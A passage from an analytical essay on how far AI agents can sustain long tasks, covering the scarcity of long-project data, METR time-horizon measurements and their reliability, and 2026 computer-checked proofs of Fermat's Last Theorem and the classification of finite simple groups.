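For agents, the substitutes for project records would be short tasks, trajectories written by other models, and simulated offices. The programs in a simulated office can be real, so Levine's objection applies mainly to the simulated people. If simulated clients always reply within a minute and never change their minds, a capable model may learn to handle them differently from real ones. Levine also told Patel that synthetic experience lets a model rehearse and compare alternatives, but that new information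 about the world still has to come from outside. An agent can therefore practice running a launch in a simulated office, but it can't learn there how real buyers will respond to a new price.

Goldberg proposes dealing with scarce data by finding narrow, profitable work for robots. He accepts that general models trained on enough data will eventually succeed, but doubts that investors and the public will wait. The work has to vary enough to produce useful data, as Ambi's parcel handling does. Spot-welding robots run all day, but companies save little of their data because every weld is nearly the same.

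The closest equivalent for agents may be a long job that follows a known procedure with different material each time, such as an annual audit or moving a company's old software to a new system. Conventional software could check each stage, and the agent's logs would gradually supply the missing project records. An agent that can do audits might then go on to related work such as tax planning, but it's less clear that it would get better at launching products.

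### Tasks a week long

Agents have become much better at long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is usually the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours in January 2026, and that she expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks.

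In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would reach a working month (167 hours) around mid-2027. The naive extrapolation in METR's earlier paper put this between mid-2028 and mid-2031, so progress has sped up during the period when the shortage of long recordings should have begun to slow it.

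Half the time isn't reliable, however. If a model is equally likely to fail in every hour of work and can't recover, its success rate is

**Success on a task of length L = 0.5^(L / h)**

where h is its time horizon. A model with a horizon of 40 hours would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes. To complete month-long projects 99% of the time, it would need a horizon of about 11,500 hours, or nearly six working years. That is eight more doublings, which would take about two and a half years at the current pace. Karpathy's nines would delay agents in this way too, but by much less than they delayed cars.

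The measurements are also getting less certain. Cotra put the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 at 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated, rather than measured, how long they take people. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. Fifty month-long tasks would take about 16,700 hours and, at the same rate, cost over $5 million. A developer who paid for this could also record the specialists at work, which would produce 100 project records.

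A more serious limitation is the type of task. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but notes in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that these are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where models can practise because a program can check their answers. METR's update included tasks that rely on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

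Scoring an argument doesn't take a person weeks, so a lack of month-long recordings probably doesn't explain that failure. Examples of good judgement may be what's missing, and those don't have to be long. This weakens the case for buying month-long recordings.

Results from ordinary work are much less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. Naam estimates that the best models had a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September at an 80% success rate. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so that figure is about 12 minutes.

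Much of that ratio comes from the method. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from the models' scores on other benchmarks, not from METR's tasks, and the ratio falls to 33 when the comparison uses the same model on both sides. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses. But even a ratio of 33 is large, and suggests that real requests are much harder for agents than well-defined tasks of the same length. If so, agents may reach a month on METR's chart well before they can run an ordinary month-long project.

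### Eleven and twenty-four days

In two mathematical projects in 2026, agents worked productively for more than a week. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, finished in 24 days.

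These were very large jobs. Even two dozen agents working around the clock for 24 days would work nearly 14,000 hours, or about 83 working months for one person. Axiom Math's project also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, so it involved more than translating the old proof into a new language. That the agents finished these jobs is evidence that agents don't inevitably lose their way after a few days.

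Part of the explanation is the proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Formalizing a long proof means dividing it into many small statements and proving each in the checker's language. The checker reports where a failed attempt goes wrong, so the agent can try again, and later steps can rely on any statement whose proof has been accepted.

A program that checks each step of a proof prevents most compounding error. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 small statements, and an agent proves each correctly in 90% of its attempts. With a checker, the agent can retry the statements it gets wrong, and the whole proof takes about 1,000 / 0.9 ≈ 1,111 attempts. Without one, the chance of getting all 1,000 right the first time is 0.9^1000, or practically zero. Marketing campaigns have no comparable program to reject a bad slogan before the team builds on it.

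The agents also started with an existing proof, in which mathematicians had already settled the goal, the approach and most of the intermediate results. Recordings of short tasks leave out exactly these decisions. People also directed the work, and a checker can't replace them entirely, because it can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement means what the mathematicians intended. The results are therefore strong evidence that agents can sustain weeks of checkable work, but much weaker evidence that they could choose a project's direction.

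Neither company has published its models' training data. The agents may have succeeded without training on any records of long projects, which would be strong evidence that such records aren't necessary. But formalization projects often take place in public code repositories that preserve years of edits and discussion, so the models could have learned from better records than most occupations have.
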